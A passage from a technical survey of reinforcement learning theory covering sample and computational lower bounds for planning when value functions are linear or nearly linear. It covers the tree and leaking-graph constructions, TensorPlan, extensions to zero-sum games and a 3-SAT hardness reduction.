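The guarantee extends to MDPs with many steps if the learner has a simulator and every policy's $Q$-function is within $\delta$ of linear. Lattimore and colleagues prove this for discounted problems, which go on forever but multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ then plays the role of the horizon. Their algorithm is a form of policy iteration:

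1. Choose a small set of state-action pairs with the weights $\rho$ from the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem.
2. From each of these pairs, simulate the current policy many times and average the total rewards.
3. Fit a linear function to these averages.
4. Switch to the policy that takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state, and repeat.

The targets in step 3 are averages of actual returns, whereas least-squares value iteration would use estimated values of next states. The regression therefore only requires the current policy's own $Q$-function to be nearly linear, and the backups of estimated functions can be arbitrarily nonlinear. The final policy is within a constant times $\delta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)^2$ of the optimum, and finding it takes about $d/(\delta^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ simulator queries, regardless of the number of states.

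Two weaknesses remained. Finding the weights $\rho$ requires the features of every state, and the error grows with the square of the horizon. *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) removes both. Its simulator needs to return only to states it has already visited, and the algorithm adds state-action pairs to its set as it finds new ones. The algorithm also changes the policy in a state only if the estimated improvement is more than twice the estimation error. This rule reduces the error to about $\delta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$, a factor of 100 smaller for $\gamma = 0.99$.

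They also prove a matching lower bound. A planner that guarantees an error of $\varepsilon$ needs at least $\exp\big(\Omega\big(d\delta^2/(\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2)\big)\big)$ queries in the worst case, which is exponential once $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\delta\sqrt d/(1-\gamma)$. The error threshold for this setting is therefore known up to logarithmic factors, but how the number of queries depends on $1/(1-\gamma)$ remains open.

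### Other ways to measure the error

The largest error over all states and actions is a demanding measure, and later papers have looked for conditions that reduce the $\sqrt d$ factor. In the tree, the weights for a leaf with a reward have about $d/2$ nonzero coordinates. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, assume that only $s$ of the $d$ weights are nonzero, and that the learner doesn't know which. The learner can then find an action within a constant times $\delta$ of the best with about $(d/\delta)^s$ queries, which is polynomial for a fixed $s$. Getting within order $s^c\delta$ of the best, with $c < 1$, can still require a number of queries exponential in a power of $s$, but a number polynomial in $s/\delta$ is enough to get within order $s\delta$.

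*Achieving Constant Regret in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) restates the entrywise theorem with a gap of $\Delta$ between good and bad actions, where the original has a gap of 1/2. Learning is exponentially hard once the error is of order $\Delta\sqrt{H/d}$, because a smaller error is enough to obscure a smaller reward.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows an error at each action proportional to that action's gap from the best one, so the linear function may fit poor actions badly but must fit the best action exactly. This condition alone does not exclude the tree, because the linear function there is exact at the rewarding leaf and off by at most $\delta$ at leaves whose gap is 1. To exclude the tree, the permitted ratio of error to gap must also be small compared with $\sqrt{H/d}$. When the error is instead bounded uniformly by $\delta$,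 the paper reports that a regret of $d\sqrt T + \delta\sqrt d\,T$ over $T$ rounds is the best possible in several bandit settings, so a learner can incur regret of about $\delta\sqrt d$ in every round.

The same $\sqrt d$ factor appears when the learner must find all the good actions. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) adds $\sqrt d$ times the misspecification bound to its confidence radius. It also proves that once this bound exceeds a constant no larger than the difference between the best and worst reward, linear features no longer reduce the number of samples the learner needs.

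For problems with many steps, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) bounds the error only for the backups that the algorithm computes, not for the backups of all functions. The error in each of these backups must still be small at every state and action. The rewards in this setting include a penalty for departing from a reference policy. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) still lists the original theorem as the lower bound for learning with a simulator when every policy's values are nearly linear.

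### What follows for games

Adding a min-player whose actions have no effect turns the tree into a zero-sum game in which the $Q$-function of every pair of policies is within $\delta$ of linear. In any 1/2-approximate Nash equilibrium or CCE of this game, the max-player reaches the rewarding leaf with probability at least 1/2, so the exponential lower bound also holds for games, even with known transitions. Because the min-player has no effect, the bound does not capture any added difficulty from having an opponent.

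The positive result also carries over to zero-sum games with $H$ steps if the learner has a simulator and the $Q$-function of *every* pair of policies is within $\delta$ of linear. The learner works backwards from the last step, so at step $h$ it already has policies $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ for the later steps. It simulates them from a small set of well-chosen states and action pairs, and fits a linear function $\hat Q_h$ to the average returns. By the regression bound above, $\hat Q_h$ is within $\eta$ of $Q_h^{\hat\mu,\hat\nu}$ everywhere, where $\eta$ is of order $\delta\sqrt d$ if the averages are accurate to within $\delta$. In each state, both players then adopt minimax strategies for the matrix game $\hat Q_h(s,\cdot,\cdot)$.

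Let $e_h$ be the most the max-player can gain from any state by deviating from step $h$ onwards, and let $\hat v$ be the value of the matrix game at state $s$. A deviation earns at most $\hat v + \eta + e_{h+1}$, and following the policy earns at least $\hat v - \eta$. Hence

$$e_h \le 2\eta + e_{h+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_1 \le 2H\eta.$$

The same holds for the min-player, and the duality gap is at most $4H\eta$, which is of order $H\delta\sqrt d$. The errors add up over the steps rather than multiplying. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) gives performance bounds for another method, and those bounds also shrink to 0 with the approximation error.

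This argument fails if only the equilibrium's $Q$-function is nearly linear, because $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ are not equilibrium policies and their values can be far from linear. The argument also needs a simulator that can start from any state.

The tree also gives little reason to think that efficient learning needs linear transitions. Its transitions are as close to linear, entry by entry, as its values are, and the one-step version is just as hard even though it has no transitions that could be nonlinear. These problems are hard because the approximation error is large compared with $1/\sqrt d$. Rewards that are only nearly linear cause the same difficulty in a game whose transitions are exactly linear.

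For the same reason, the theorem does not show that exactly linear values are hard to learn. At $\delta = 0$ the exponential term equals 1. In the tree, if the values at the last move were exactly linear in 33,272 features, the learner could query that many leaves with linearly independent features, solve for the weights and compute the reward of every other leaf. Better features would not make the construction work for exactly linear values either. The 537 million possible reward functions are linearly independent, so a feature map that represents all of them exactly needs 537 million dimensions, as many as a table has entries.

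Du and colleagues left the case of exactly linear $Q^*$ open, apart from special cases such as deterministic transitions, where a 2013 algorithm by Wen and Van Roy needs only polynomially many trajectories. A hard example with exactly linear $Q^*$ has to hide the reward in some other way. The first such example uses exponentially many actions to hide it, as Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021) note in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*.

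## Exactly linear optimal values: lower bounds on the data needed

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) settled the question that Du and colleagues had left open. It constructs MDPs in which $Q^*$ is exactly linear in known features and proves that every algorithm needs a number of simulator queries exponential in $d$ or in $H$. Only $Q^*$ is assumed to be linear, not the values of other policies or the backups of linear functions.

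### Errors that multiply

We can see the difficulty in least-squares value iteration, even when the learner has a simulator and can sample any state-action pair. At each step, the learner queries a small set of well-chosen state-action pairs, as in the one-step method of Lattimore and colleagues, and averages many samples of $r + \max_{a'} \hat Q_{h+1}(s',a')$ at each pair. Let $E_h$ be the largest error of $\hat Q_h$ over all states and actions, and $\beta$ the largest sampling error in the averages.

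The averages estimate the backup of $\hat Q_{h+1}$, which differs from $Q_h^*$ by at most $E_{h+1}$. Only $Q_h^*$ has to be linear, so the regression fits a function that may be off from linear by $E_{h+1}$. The error bound for misspecified regression then applies with $E_{h+1}$ in place of $\delta$. The fit is within $E_{h+1} + (E_{h+1} + \beta)\sqrt{2d}$ of the backup, and the backup is within $E_{h+1}$ of $Q^*_h$. Hence

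$$E_h \le (2 + \sqrt{2d})\,E_{h+1} + \beta\sqrt{2d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E_1 \le \beta\big((2+\sqrt{2d})^H - 1\big).$$

With $d = H = 10$, the sampling error grows by a factor of up to 129 million. If the backups of linear functions were linear, each regression would add only $\beta\sqrt{2d}$, and the total would be at most $45\beta$. Brantley and Kakade say the factor of $\sqrt d$ arises because least squares controls the average error over the queried pairs, while the next backup requires a bound on the worst error over all pairs.

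To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, the learner must make $\beta$ small enough to offset this growth. Weisz and colleagues show that about $H^5(2d)^{H+1}/\varepsilon^2$ queries suffice, though their abstract omits the factor $2^{H+1}$. This bound is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed horizon, growing as $d^3$ when $H = 2$, but exponential in $H$. The lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth.

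### A tree that hides the best action

The hard MDPs have $k$ actions. One of them, $a^*$, is the best action in every state where the learner can still earn reward, but the learner does not know which one it is. Each action $a$ has a unit vector $v_a$ in $d-1$ dimensions, and any two of these vectors have an inner product of at most 1/5 in absolute value. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such vectors exist for $k$ up to $e^{(d-1)/200}$. Weisz and colleagues allow limits other than 1/5, but 1/5 gives the simplest formulas.

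A state is the sequence of actions taken so far, so the states form a tree with up to $k$ branches at each node. There is also one "game-over" state per step, which pays nothing and leads only to the next game-over state. The rules are as follows:

- Playing $a^*$ pays a reward and ends the game.
- Repeating an earlier action pays nothing and ends the game.
- Any other action pays nothing and adds itself to the sequence.
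- At the last step, an action that is neither $a^*$ nor a repeat pays 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise.

Let $m$ be the number of steps left, including the current one, and let $\tau = 2^{-H}/3$. The features and the weights are

$$\phi(s,a) = \big(0.6\cdot 2^m - 0.7,\ \ 2^m \sigma_{s,a}\, v_a\big), \qquad w = \tau\,(1,\, v_{a^*}),$$

with zero features for repeated actions and game-over states. The numbers $\sigma$ equal 1 at the root. After action $a$ in state $s$, the next state $sa$ has

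$$\sigma_{sa,a'} = 2\sigma_{s,a}\langle v_a, v_{a'}\rangle + 0.6.$$

Since the inner products are at most 1/5, every $\sigma$ lies between 1/5 and 1. Repeating an action has to end the game because its vector has inner product 1 with itself, which would put $\sigma$ outside this range.

The reward for $a^*$ equals the linear prediction $\langle \phi, w\rangle$ by definition, and so does the probability of a reward for other actions at the last step. It remains to check a wrong action $a$ at an earlier step, which should be worth as much as playing $a^*$ one step later. That value is

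$$\tau\Big(0.6\cdot 2^{m-1} - 0.7 + 2^{m-1}\big[2\sigma_{s,a}\langle v_a,v_{a^*}\rangle + 0.6\big]\Big) = \tau\big(0.6\cdot 2^m - 0.7 + 2^m\sigma_{s,a}\langle v_a, v_{a^*}\rangle\big),$$

which is exactly the linear prediction for $a$. The formula for $\sigma$ treats each next action $a'$ as if it were the best one, so the features are the same whichever action is $a^*$. They give nothing away.

Delay is expensive in this game, because the value of the best action roughly halves with every step. For $H = 30$, the values of $Q^*$ are:

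| Step | $a^*$ | Other new actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| 16 | 0.000008 to 0.000016 | 0.000004 to 0.000008 |
| 30 | $2.8\cdot10^{-10}$ to $7.8\cdot10^{-10}$ | $0.3\cdot10^{-10}$ to $2.8\cdot10^{-10}$ |

At the first step, $a^*$ has a much higher value than the other actions, and the values are exactly linear in $d$ features. In a one-step problem, querying $d$ actions with linearly independent features would reveal $w$. Here the simulator returns rewards, not values, and every wrong action at step 1 has reward 0. Its value comes entirely from the chance to play $a^*$ later. Without knowing $a^*$, the learner can observe linear rewards only at the last step, where each reward is 1 with probability less than one in 3 billion and 0 otherwise.

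The lower bound depends on the coin tosses. If the last step gave the expected reward instead, about $d$ queries there would be enough to determine $w$ and hence $a^*$. This is consistent with the guarantee of Wen and Van Roy's algorithm for fully deterministic MDPs, which plays suboptimally in at most $d$ episodes.

### Counting the queries

The proof compares the game with a decoy in which no action is special and every reward is 0. If a learner makes $n \le k/4$ queries in the decoy, there is some action $a$ that it tries with probability at most 1/4. Suppose $a$ is the best action of the real game. Until the learner tries $a$, the simulator responds exactly as in the decoy, except for a possible reward at the last step, which has probability at most $\tau$ per query. If $n \le (1/\tau - 1)/3.5$, the learner sees no such reward with probability at least 3/4. So with probability at least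 $(3/4)^2 = 9/16$, it has learned nothing about $a$ and has not picked it, and any other first action loses at least 1/4.

It follows that an algorithm whose policy is always within 9/128 of the optimum must make at least $9n/32$ queries on average. With $H = 30$ and $d = 4{,}500$, there are about 5.9 billion actions, and the bound is about 259 million queries. In general it is

$$\min\big\{e^{\Omega(d)},\ \Omega(2^H)\big\}.$$

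For discounted MDPs, which have no fixed horizon, the bound is $e^{\Omega(d)}$. Both hold even with a simulator.

Reducing the inner products to at most $(d-1)^{-1/4}$ makes the value of $a^*$ fall by a factor of about $d^{1/4}/2$ per step instead of 2, but the construction can then have only about $e^{\sqrt{d-1}/8}$ actions. The lower bound becomes roughly the smaller of $e^{\sqrt{d-1}/8}$ and $(d^{1/4}/2)^H$. The second term is a power of $d$ with an exponent proportional to $H$, like the upper bound for least-squares value iteration. Some multiplication of errors is therefore unavoidable, although the two exponents differ.

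The huge action set alone does not explain the difficulty. When every policy has linear values, the algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues needs only polynomially many queries for any number of actions. With $H = 1$, that assumption is the same as linear $Q^*$, so the two differ only when there are several steps.

### A gap between the best and second-best actions

In the tree, the best action at the last step is better than the others by less than a billionth. A natural remedy is to assume a constant gap $\Delta$, meaning that in every state the best action is worth at least $\Delta$ more than any suboptimal action.

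With a simulator, this is enough to learn from a number of samples polynomial in $d$, $H$, $1/\Delta$ and $1/\varepsilon$, as Du and colleagues proved in 2019. The learner estimates $Q^*$ at the last step to within less than $\Delta/2$, which identifies an optimal action in every state. It can then simulate optimal play at the last step, so at the step before it can regress on returns whose mean is exactly $Q^*$. The same holds at each earlier step, and estimation errors don't carry over because they never change which action comes out best.

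Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, proved that a constant gap does not help in online play. Their MDP has a state $\bar a$ for each action $a$ and an absorbing state $f$. Every action again has a unit vector $v_a$, with inner products of at most 1/6 in absolute value, and an episode starts in a random state $\bar a$. From state $\bar a_1$, a new action $a_2$ other than $a^*$ leads to $\bar a_2$ with probability

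$$p = \langle v_{a_1}, v_{a_2}\rangle + \tfrac13,$$

which lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Otherwise the episode falls into $f$, where the best the learner can do is earn 0. They call this a "leaking complete graph", since a learner can move from almost any state to any other but leaks into $f$ at least half the time.

Playing $a^*$ from $\bar a_1$ pays $\langle v_{a_1}, v_{a^*}\rangle + 1/3$ and leads to $f$, and this is also the state's optimal value. The wrong action $a_2$ has reward $-p/3$, so its value is

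$$Q^*(\bar a_1, a_2) = -\tfrac{p}{3} + p\Big(\langle v_{a_2}, v_{a^*}\rangle + \tfrac13\Big) = \langle p\,v_{a_2},\, v_{a^*}\rangle.$$

The learner knows $p\,v_{a_2}$, so this is linear in known features with unknown weights $v_{a^*}$. Wrong actions of this kind have value at most $1/12$. Repeating the current state's own action gives a reward of $1/8$ and ends the episode. Since $a^*$ has value at least $1/6$ in every other state, the gap is at least $1/24$ at every step.

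In this MDP, the chance of staying outside $f$ shrinks over time, but values do not. Until the last step, the rewards and transitions of wrong actions carry no information about $a^*$, and an episode of 30 steps reaches the last step outside $f$ with probability at most $2^{-29}$, about one in 537 million. The learner could also find $a^*$ by chance, but with $d = 5{,}800$ there are more than 500 million actions to choose from. Every online algorithm therefore needs $2^{\Omega(\min\{d,H\})}$ samples to get within 0.05 of the optimum. With a simulator, the learner avoids this obstacle by starting directly at the last step, where rewards are linear and free of noise.

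This is an exponential separation between online play and a simulator, whereas in tabular problems the best sample complexities for the two are nearly the same. The lower bound holds even when every state can be reached reliably by some policy. Wang and colleagues show this by modifying the MDP so that $a^*$ leads to a special state from which every other state is reachable. The problem remains hard because the learner still has to find $a^*$ first.

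They also give two further conditions under which online learning with a constant gap takes polynomially many episodes, regardless of the number of actions. The first bounds the variance of the loss. For every policy $\pi$ and every step, it requires

$$\mathbb E\big[|V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)|^2\big] \le C\,\Big(\mathbb E\big[|V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)|\big]\Big)^2,$$

where $s$ is the state that $\pi$ reaches. A policy that loses a constant amount in a state it reaches with probability $q$, and nothing elsewhere, forces $C$ to be at least $1/q$. In the leaking graph, $q$ can be exponentially small, so $C$ is exponentially large. The second condition, hypercontractivity, limits how much of the feature distribution's weight can sit in rare, extreme directions. It holds for Gaussian features, for example. Both conditions have to hold for every policy, which makes them hard to check in advance.

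Few new remedies have appeared since. In 2026, Ke and colleagues still describe the algorithms for linear $Q^*$ as requiring either a fully deterministic system, a gap together with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, or a gap together with a simulator.

### TensorPlan: few actions and a linear $V^*$

Both constructions need exponentially many actions. Weisz and colleagues showed in 2021 that a small action set makes planning easy under a closely related assumption, that the optimal state values are linear, $V^*(s) = \langle \varphi(s), \theta^*\rangle$. Their algorithm, TensorPlan, uses a simulator that can return to previously visited states.

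TensorPlan keeps a set of candidate weights $\theta$ and proceeds by trial and elimination:

1. Pick the candidate that predicts the highest value at the starting state.
2. Simulate episodes. In each state, look for an action $a$ that is consistent with the candidate, meaning that $\langle \varphi(s),\theta\rangle$ equals the expected reward plus the expected value of $\langle\varphi(s'),\theta\rangle$ at the next state. Take that action.
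3. If some state has no consistent action, discard every candidate that fails there, and start again.
4. If enough episodes pass without a failure, keep the candidate and always play consistent actions.

A candidate that passes the test achieves the value it predicts, because the expected rewards along a consistent path add up to the predicted value at the start. The true $\theta^*$ always passes, since the optimal action is consistent with it. It therefore stays in the set, so the most optimistic remaining candidate predicts at least the optimal value.

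The number of failures is what makes the method work. For a single action, consistency is a linear equation in $\theta$. The test asks whether *some* action satisfies its equation, which is true exactly when the product over all actions is zero:

$$\prod_{a}\Big(r(s,a) + \big\langle \mathbb E[\varphi(s')\mid s,a] - \varphi(s),\ \theta\big\rangle\Big) = 0.$$

This product is a polynomial of degree $A$ in $\theta$, where $A$ is the number of actions, and it is linear in the $(d+1)^A$ products of $A$ coordinates of $(1,\theta)$. Each failing candidate satisfies all the earlier equations but violates the new one, so the new equation is independent of the earlier ones. At most $(d+1)^A$ equations can be independent, so there are at most that many failures. For $d = 10$, the bound is 121 failures with two actions and 26 billion with ten.

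With random rewards and transitions, the planner can check the equations only approximately, and the total number of queries becomes polynomial in $(dH/\varepsilon)^A$ and in a known bound on the length of $\theta^*$. This bound does not cover computation. Step 1 maximises over a set defined by polynomial equations, and the computational hardness result of Kane and colleagues applies even when $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are both linear.

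### How few actions are enough for hardness

A bound with $A$ in the exponent can be useful for two actions but not for a hundred. Weisz and colleagues show with a simple example that some exponential dependence on $A$ is natural. A walker moves on the grid $\{-1,0,1\}^d$, changing one coordinate by 1 at each step, and incurs a cost of 1 per step until it stops at a hidden corner $s^*$. The optimal cost is the walking distance to $s^*$, which equals $d - \langle s, s^*\rangle$ and is linear in the position $s$. There are $2^d$ corners and only about $2d$ actions, so the number of queries needed to find $s^*$ is exponential in the number of actions. The example needs an infinite horizon because, with a fixed number of steps, the cost from a distant state would be capped at the number of steps left and the linear formula would fail.

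Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, adapted the idea to a fixed horizon. The secret is again a corner $w^*$ of a hypercube, now $\{-1,1\}^p$, which the learner tries to guess. Each guess takes $p$ steps, and at each step the learner picks one of the $p$ coordinates to flip. Successive guesses must differ in at least a quarter of the coordinates. If a guess agrees with $w^*$ in more than three quarters of the coordinates, the episode ends with the best reward still available. Otherwise the reward still available is multiplied by at most 25/32, and the learner guesses again. After $K$ failed guesses, the episode ends with a reward that is 1 with probability at most $(25/32)^{K+1}$ and 0 otherwise.

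The logic is the same as in the tree. The coin toss at the end almost never pays, and a given guess is close enough to only a fraction $e^{-p/8}$ of all corners, so a learner needs $2^{\Omega(\min\{p,K\})}$ queries. The new part is the feature map. The penalty for a guess that differs from the previous one in $x$ coordinates is

$$g(x) = 1 - \frac{x}{p} + \frac{x(x-1)}{2p^2},$$

and the best policy always moves the current guess towards $w^*$ as fast as possible. Its value is then a polynomial of degree four in the coordinates of $w^*$, which is linear in about $p^4$ features. The horizon is $H \approx Kp$. Choosing $p$ of order $\min\{d^{1/4}, H^{1/2}\}$ gives the theorem: with at least that many actions, planning takes

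$$2^{\Omega(\min\{d^{1/4},\,H^{1/2}\})}$$

queries, even with deterministic transitions.

The bound is meaningful only for very large problems. With $p = 100$, there are about 100 million features and the horizon is about 10,000, but the constants in the proof give a lower bound of only about 840 queries. With $p = 400$, the lower bound is more than $10^{19}$. The theorem therefore describes growth rates and implies little about problems with a few thousand features.

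The lower bound rules out, as a general method, replacing each choice among $A$ actions with $\log_2 A$ yes-or-no choices and then running TensorPlan on the resulting problem, which has only two actions per step. The intermediate states need features of their own, and if a small feature map always existed for them, the combined method would contradict the lower bound.

For a fixed number of actions, TensorPlan extends to linear $Q^*$ when transitions are deterministic and rewards are random. The test then checks whether some next action $a'$ satisfies $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta\rangle = r(s,a) + \langle\phi(s',a'),\theta\rangle$, which can again be written as a product of linear factors equal to zero. With random transitions, the maximum over $a'$ is inside an average over next states, so this factoring no longer applies. Whether a fixed number of actions makes linear $Q^*$ learnable in that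 case was open in 2021 and appears to remain open. The 2025 paper *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* still cites the exponential bounds of 2020 and 2021 as the known results for linear $Q^*$. For action sets that grow with $d$ and $H$ but more slowly than $\min\{d^{1/4},H^{1/2}\}$, all that is known is that the amount of data TensorPlan needs is no longer polynomial.

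### All states or only reachable ones

The exponential lower bound for few actions also holds when $V^*$ and $Q^*$ are both linear, if linearity is assumed only at states that play can reach. Du and others proved in 2021 that a polynomial number of samples suffices for any number of actions if both are linear at *every* state, including unreachable ones, and the learner knows all the features in advance.

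This is because features in unreachable states still carry information. A learner that knows both functions are linear everywhere can discard, without a single query, all weights for which $\max_a \langle \phi(s,a), \theta\rangle$ differs from $\langle \varphi(s), \theta\rangle$ at some state. In the hypercube game, the states that would reveal the secret are those whose last completed guess is close to $w^*$, but play never reaches them because such a guess ends the episode. Under the weaker assumption, the optimal values need not be linear in the features at these states, and the learner cannot tell which states they are. If it knew which states were reachable, it could delete the others and return to the easy case.

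Which version is more realistic depends on the application. Weisz and colleagues point out that in robotics the set of reachable positions often has a complicated shape, which features would have to encode to describe the optimal values everywhere. Linearity at reachable states is therefore the more plausible assumption there, and it is the one under which planning is hard.

### Consequences for games

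These lower bounds also hold for zero-sum Markov games, since an MDP is a game in which the min-player's actions have no effect. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) extends tabular lower bounds to games in the same way. Linear equilibrium values alone therefore cannot guarantee learning from a feasible amount of data, with or without a simulator.

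The bound for least-squares value iteration also holds for zero-sum Markov games. Changing each payoff of a zero-sum matrix game by at most $\varepsilon$ changes its value by at most $\varepsilon$, as with a maximum, so the recursion for $E_h$ is the same. A player who uses the minimax strategies of an accurate $\hat Q$ also loses little to a best response. A simulator and linear equilibrium values are therefore enough for games with a short, fixed horizon, with a number of samples polynomial in $d$.

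The other positive results transfer less directly. The gap argument stops errors from spreading by identifying the optimal action exactly. In matching pennies the equilibrium is a mixture, and any small error in the payoffs shifts it, so some error always reaches the previous step. TensorPlan searches for one action whose backup matches the state's value. In a simultaneous-move game, that value is an average over mixed strategies and need not equal the backup of any single pair of actions, so the product over actions need not be zero.

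Games may therefore be harder than MDPs under this assumption, but no published lower bound appears to use the opponent to show it. An attempt in the tabular setting suggests why this is difficult. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL* tries to raise the lower bound's dependence on the action sets from $A + B$ to $AB$, but finds that changing a few payoffs barely changes the equilibrium value of a matrix game, so a learner need not know every payoff accurately. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) does prove a lower bound that comes from having many players. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game with $m$ players, two actions each and a single step takes $2^{\Omega(m)}$ samples. However, that bound is for arbitrary payoffs. If the payoffs were exactly linear in $d$ known features of the joint action, about $d$ noise-free queries would determine all of them.

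## Both optimal value functions linear: little data but hard computation

If $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are both linear at every state and the learner knows all the features in advance, a polynomial number of episodes is enough for any number of actions, even in online play. Du, Kakade and others proved this in *Bilinear Classes* (2021), but their algorithm has to solve a computationally hard optimisation problem after every batch of episodes.

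### Why a few batches are enough

Write $Q_h^*(s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), w_h^*\rangle$ and $V_h^*(s) = \langle \varphi(s), \theta_h^*\rangle$. A candidate consists of weights $w_h$ and $\theta_h$ for every step. Before it sees any data, the learner discards all candidates that contradict themselves, and keeps those with

$$\max_a \langle \phi(s,a), w_h\rangle = \langle \varphi(s), \theta_h\rangle \quad \text{for all } s.$$

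The learner tests the remaining candidates with their Bellman residuals, $\langle \phi(s,a), w_h\rangle - r - \langle \varphi(s'), \theta_{h+1}\rangle$, where $r$ and $s'$ are the observed reward and next state. The true weights have an average residual of 0. For any other candidate, the average residual at step $h$ under a policy $\pi$ is therefore

$$\big\langle w_h - w_h^*,\ \mathbb E_\pi[\phi(s_h,a_h)]\big\rangle - \big\langle \theta_{h+1} - \theta_{h+1}^*,\ \mathbb E_\pi[\varphi(s_{h+1})]\big\rangle.$$

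This is an inner product of two vectors with $2d$ entries. One contains the candidate's errors, and the other contains average features that depend only on the policy that collected the data, so we can test every candidate with one batch of episodes. If only $Q^*$ were linear, the residual would contain $\max_{a'}\langle \phi(s',a'), w_{h+1}\rangle$ and would not be linear in the weights.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

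1. Among the candidates whose residuals are near 0 on all past data, choose the one that predicts the highest value at the starting state.
2. Play the candidate's greedy policy for a batch of episodes and average its residuals at each step.
3. Stop if all the averages are near 0. Otherwise add the batch to the data, which rules the candidate out, and start again.

A candidate's two functions agree with each other, so the value it predicts at the start equals the value its policy achieves plus the sum of its average residuals. As in TensorPlan, the true weights are never eliminated, so a chosen candidate whose residuals are near 0 has a near-optimal policy.

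Suppose the averages are exact. When a candidate fails at step $h$, its error vector is orthogonal to all the earlier feature vectors for that step but not to the new one. The new vector is therefore linearly independent of the earlier ones, which can happen at most $2d$ times per step. With $d = H = 10$, there are at most 200 failures, regardless of the number of actions. Sampling noise adds logarithmic factors and requires polynomially large batches.

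### The search over weights

Choosing the best candidate requires no additional data, but it is a difficult optimisation problem. The objective and the tests on past data are linear in the weights. The difficulty comes from requiring the two functions to agree. No action's predicted value may exceed the state's value, which is a set of linear inequalities, but some action must also attain the state's value, and the learner has to work out which one.

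The candidates that satisfy this second half do not form a convex set. For example, a state may have two actions with predicted values $w_1$ and $w_2$, and a predicted state value $\theta$. Both $(w_1,w_2,\theta) = (1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ are consistent, but their midpoint $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,1)$ is not, because the larger action value is $\tfrac12$. Each state adds a choice of which action attains the maximum, and there can be exponentially many states. With $d = 100$, a direct search over a grid with ten values per weight would have to check $10^{200}$ candidates for a single step.

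Kane and colleagues noted in 2022 that all known algorithms with polynomial sample complexity for these problems took time exponential in $d$ or $H$, even with a constant number of actions. They asked whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

### Hiding a satisfiability problem in an MDP

Their answer is a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value, true or false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the $v$ variables satisfies every clause. Checking an assignment is easy, but no known algorithm finds a satisfying one in polynomial time for every formula that has one. The reduction uses formulas with at most one satisfying assignment. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm for this special case would imply NP = RP.

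A state of the MDP consists of an assignment and the number of steps taken so far. In each state, the environment presents the first clause that the assignment violates, and each of the learner's three actions flips a different variable in that clause. For example, if all variables are false and the clause requires $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_3$ to be true, the learner sets one of them to true. If the solution makes $x_1$ and $x_2$ true and $x_3$ false, flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ moves the assignment closer to the solution, and flipping $x_3$ moves it farther away. At least one action always moves the assignment closer, because the solution satisfies the clause and so must differ from the current assignment in at least one of the clause's variables.

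The episode ends when the learner reaches the solution or after $H$ steps. Let $\ell$ be the number of steps taken and $\delta$ the number of variables that differ from the solution. The learner then receives a reward of 1 with probability

$$\Big(1 - \frac{\ell+\delta}{H+v}\Big)^r$$

and 0 otherwise, where $r$ is a whole number chosen in the reduction. All other rewards are 0.

This formula also gives $V^*$ at every state, because each move raises $\ell$ by 1 and lowers $\delta$ by at most 1, so $\ell + \delta$ never falls, and a learner who always flips a wrong variable keeps it constant. If we write assignments as vectors $x$ of $+1$s and $-1$s and the solution as $x^*$, then $\delta = (v - \langle x, x^*\rangle)/2$. The value is therefore a polynomial of degree $r$ in the coordinates of $x^*$, so it is linear in the products of up to $r$ of these coordinates, which serve as the unknown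 weights. The features depend only on $x$ and $\ell$, so they contain no information about the solution. $Q^*$ is also linear, because the value of an action is the value of the state it leads to.

With $v = 100$, $r = 3$ and $H = 10^6$, there are 166,751 features. The optimal policy earns at least 0.9997. A learner that has not found the solution after a million steps receives a reward with probability at most one in a trillion, so a policy within 1/4 of the optimum must reach the solution.

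A fast learner would then give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm runs the learner and simulates the environment by flipping variables, looking up violated clauses and computing features from the formula. Computing the reward after $H$ steps would require the solution, so the algorithm always returns 0 instead. Unless the learner plays close to a trillion episodes, it would almost certainly see only zeros for this reward in the real environment too. If the formula has a solution, the learner probably finds it, and the algorithm can check it. If the learner finds nothing, the algorithm reports that there is no solution.

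The same argument works for a learner with running time $d^q$ for any fixed $q$. With $H = v^r$, the chance of a reward after $H$ steps is at most about $v^{-r(r-1)}$, while the learner makes only about $v^{rq}$ queries. Choosing $r = q+2$ makes the learner unlikely to see a reward, and the computation takes time $v^{O(q^2)}$, which is polynomial in $v$ because $q$ is fixed. So unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the optimum with probability 0.9 in time polynomial in $d$. This holds even with a simulator and deterministic transitions, and even with two actions, because two yes-or-no choices can replace each choice among three.

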